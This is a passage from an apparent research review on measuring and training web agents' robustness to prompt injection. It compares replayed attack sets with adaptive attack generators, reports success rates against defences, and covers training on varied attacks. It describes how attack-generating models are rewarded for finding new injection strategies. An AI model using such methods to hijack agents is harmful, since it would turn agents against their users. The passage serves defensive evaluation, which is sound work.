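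According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the competition. Anthropic's current set is the one with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. TechFeed reports that it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results, in which the attack success rate fell from 0.5% on Opus 4.8 to 0.2% on Opus 5 for a single attempt, and from 5.5% to 2.0% within 15 attempts. If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the rate within 15 attempts would be about 3%. The lower observed rate suggests that the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios, which Anthropic could examine first.

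Replaying the set tests whether a model resists attacks that worked on earlier models, and allows direct comparisons because every model faces the same texts. AutoPI keeps the scenarios but discards the saved attacks and writes new ones for the target, which tests whether an attacker with a given budget can find any attack that works. AutoPI succeeded in 14 of 41 scenarios, but this result can't be compared with Anthropic's 2.0% because the target was Qwen3.6-35B and AutoPI had up to 529 attempts per scenario. Qwen3.6-35B also wrote the attacks, simulated the tools and judged the results, so its mistakes could have affected the score.

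The source of the attacks may have mattered a lot in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8. The fixed set succeeded in 5.5% of cases within 15 attempts, while the professional red-teamers' attacks succeeded in 62.8% of browser environments within ten. The environments differ, so the gap has more than one cause. But the red-teamers had developed their attacks on Opus 4.7, the previous model, and attacks should transfer better between similar models.

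Damianakis and Psounis also replayed attacks to test defences for tool-using agents. For each scenario in which AutoPI had succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B, they reran one successful payload unchanged with a defence in place. On the 351 scenarios that all three defences supported, 7.7% of the payloads still worked with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. They treat these rates as lower bounds because AutoPI did not adapt the payloads to each defence.

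### Training on saved attacks

Developers also use saved attacks to train models. Those attacks then become a weaker test, because the model may have learned to recognise their wording without learning to resist others. *TRACER* (2026) measures this effect for a training method, though it tests models that answer questions from retrieved documents, not web agents. Before training, each group of attacks succeeded in 63% to 70% of cases. Afterwards, the original templates succeeded in 6.1%, new paraphrases in 10.0%, and attacks aimed at the trained behaviour in 23.8%. A tester who replayed only the original templates would have measured about a quarter of the targeted attacks' success rate.

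Training can also shift a weakness to another kind of input. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that early versions of the model trained to recognise injections in tool output became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that the user pasted. Replaying attacks only in tool output would have missed this.

### Whether varied attacks train better models

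An attack model that keeps reusing one trick provides narrow training data. Adding such data seems to have backfired in one result that Damianakis and Psounis cite. The added attacks clustered on two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The original experiment, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, had more mixed results. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small tool-using model, on handwritten attacks and attacks generated by RL-Hammer, then tested it on AgentDojo.

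| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, one unseen family (InjecAgent) | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| Attack success, average of five held-out families | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Attack success, adaptive search on 40 vulnerable cases | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| User tasks completed without an attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

The model became more robust on average, though it completed fewer ordinary tasks. On the InjecAgent family, successes rose from about 108 to 129 in 420 cases, which could be due to chance if the cases are independent. The "before" figures appear to come from the model without any training against attacks. A model trained only on the handwritten attacks would have been a better baseline, because it would have shown what RL-Hammer's attacks added.

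The average improvement may also be overstated. RL-Hammer's attacks had converged on two of AgentDojo's templates, and both are among the five held-out families, so the model had probably seen attacks similar to two of the "unseen" families. The experiment is good evidence that training on narrow attacks leaves weaknesses in place, but only weak evidence that it creates new ones.

The same researchers developed ReTA, a training method that rewards the attack model for variety. A language model describes the strategy behind each successful attack, and the system builds a dictionary of recurring strategies from these descriptions. A judge model then scores how well the dictionary explains each new attack, from s = 1 (hardly at all) to s = 5 (completely), and the attack model earns a bonus of

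1 − (s − 1) / 4.

An unfamiliar strategy receives a reward of up to 1, and a paraphrase of a familiar one receives almost none. Every 50 training steps, the system adds successful new strategies to the dictionary, which reduces the reward for repeating them.

To test the bonus, the researchers trained a new defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase and measured how often attacks from another family succeeded against it. With the bonus, the success rate fell from 50% against the first phase's defender to 20% against the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. These trends support the case for variety, but the final rates differ by only five percentage points, and the starting rates differed by 30.

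The effect was larger in a later comparison, where an adaptive search succeeded in 20 of 40 cases against a model trained only on handwritten attacks and in 7 of 40 against one trained on ReTA's varied attacks. The varied attacks also came from an adaptive attacker, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. The complete method, which also trains the model to check each action against the user's request, reduced successful attacks to 3 of 40. The resulting model completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, close to the untrained model's 61.9%.

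Research on jailbreaks has isolated the effect of attack variety more cleanly. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), Dabas and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant and found that covering more attack skills made models more robust to unseen jailbreaks. A similar experiment on web agents would train one copy of an agent on a narrow set of attacks and another on an equally large but varied set, then test both with a new adaptive attacker. Damianakis and Psounis propose such a comparison for AutoPI's attacks but haven't trained a model on them.

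### A working cycle

A developer can combine adaptive and fixed testing in a cycle: discover attacks, verify them, remove near-duplicates, freeze the rest as a test set, run it on each new version of the agent, and search for attacks again. Some of these steps are supported by much better evidence than others.

The competition's transfer results support searching for new attacks on several models, including the most robust one available. Finding attacks that succeed on robust models takes many attempts, but those attacks are the most likely to work on other models. The developer's own agent should also be included, because attacks found on other models may miss its particular weaknesses.

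A state check should decide which attacks to save, because in the TAP experiments only 29.4% of the payloads that the judge model marked as successful achieved the attacker's goal on GPT-5. Each saved attack also needs several runs, because many succeed once by luck. Five runs are enough to find most of the reliable ones, since an attack that works half the time has a 3% chance of failing all five. The tester should record the success rate from these new runs as the baseline for later comparisons.

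Near-duplicates can distort both testing and training. If 80 of 100 attacks use the same trick, blocking that trick could cut the success rate by 80 percentage points and leave the other 20 attacks untouched. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies before counting successes, then used an embedding model to find groups of similar attacks. Grouping by technique would catch reworded copies. But a small change can decide whether an attack works, as when AdvAgent changed one pronoun, so a tester might keep the variants and count each group once. No direct test shows how much this grouping improves a suite for web agents.

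Before freezing the set, the developer should keep some attacks out of training. *TRACER* found that the trained model resisted paraphrases of known attacks more easily than attacks aimed at its defence, which suggests holding out whole techniques as well as paraphrases. Anthropic kept its 129 browser environments out of training, which protects against the model memorising those pages, but the model may still be familiar with the techniques.

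Retesting works well as a check for new faults if the tester also confirms that the agent received the payload and can still do the user's task. It is cheap only if the suite stays small. At SIR's cost of about $5 per run on Claude Opus 4.8, running 100 saved attacks five times each would cost $2,500, slightly more than SIR's entire search on that model.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked almost immune in Anthropic's browser test until it faced new attacks in new environments, which is a strong reason to search again. A near-zero score on the frozen set and any training on the saved attacks are also good reasons to start a new search. Otherwise, how often to search is a matter of judgement. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly competitions, but a web agent can change much more often than that, and a new tool or a change in how the scaffold displays pages can create a vulnerability that no saved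 attack exploits.
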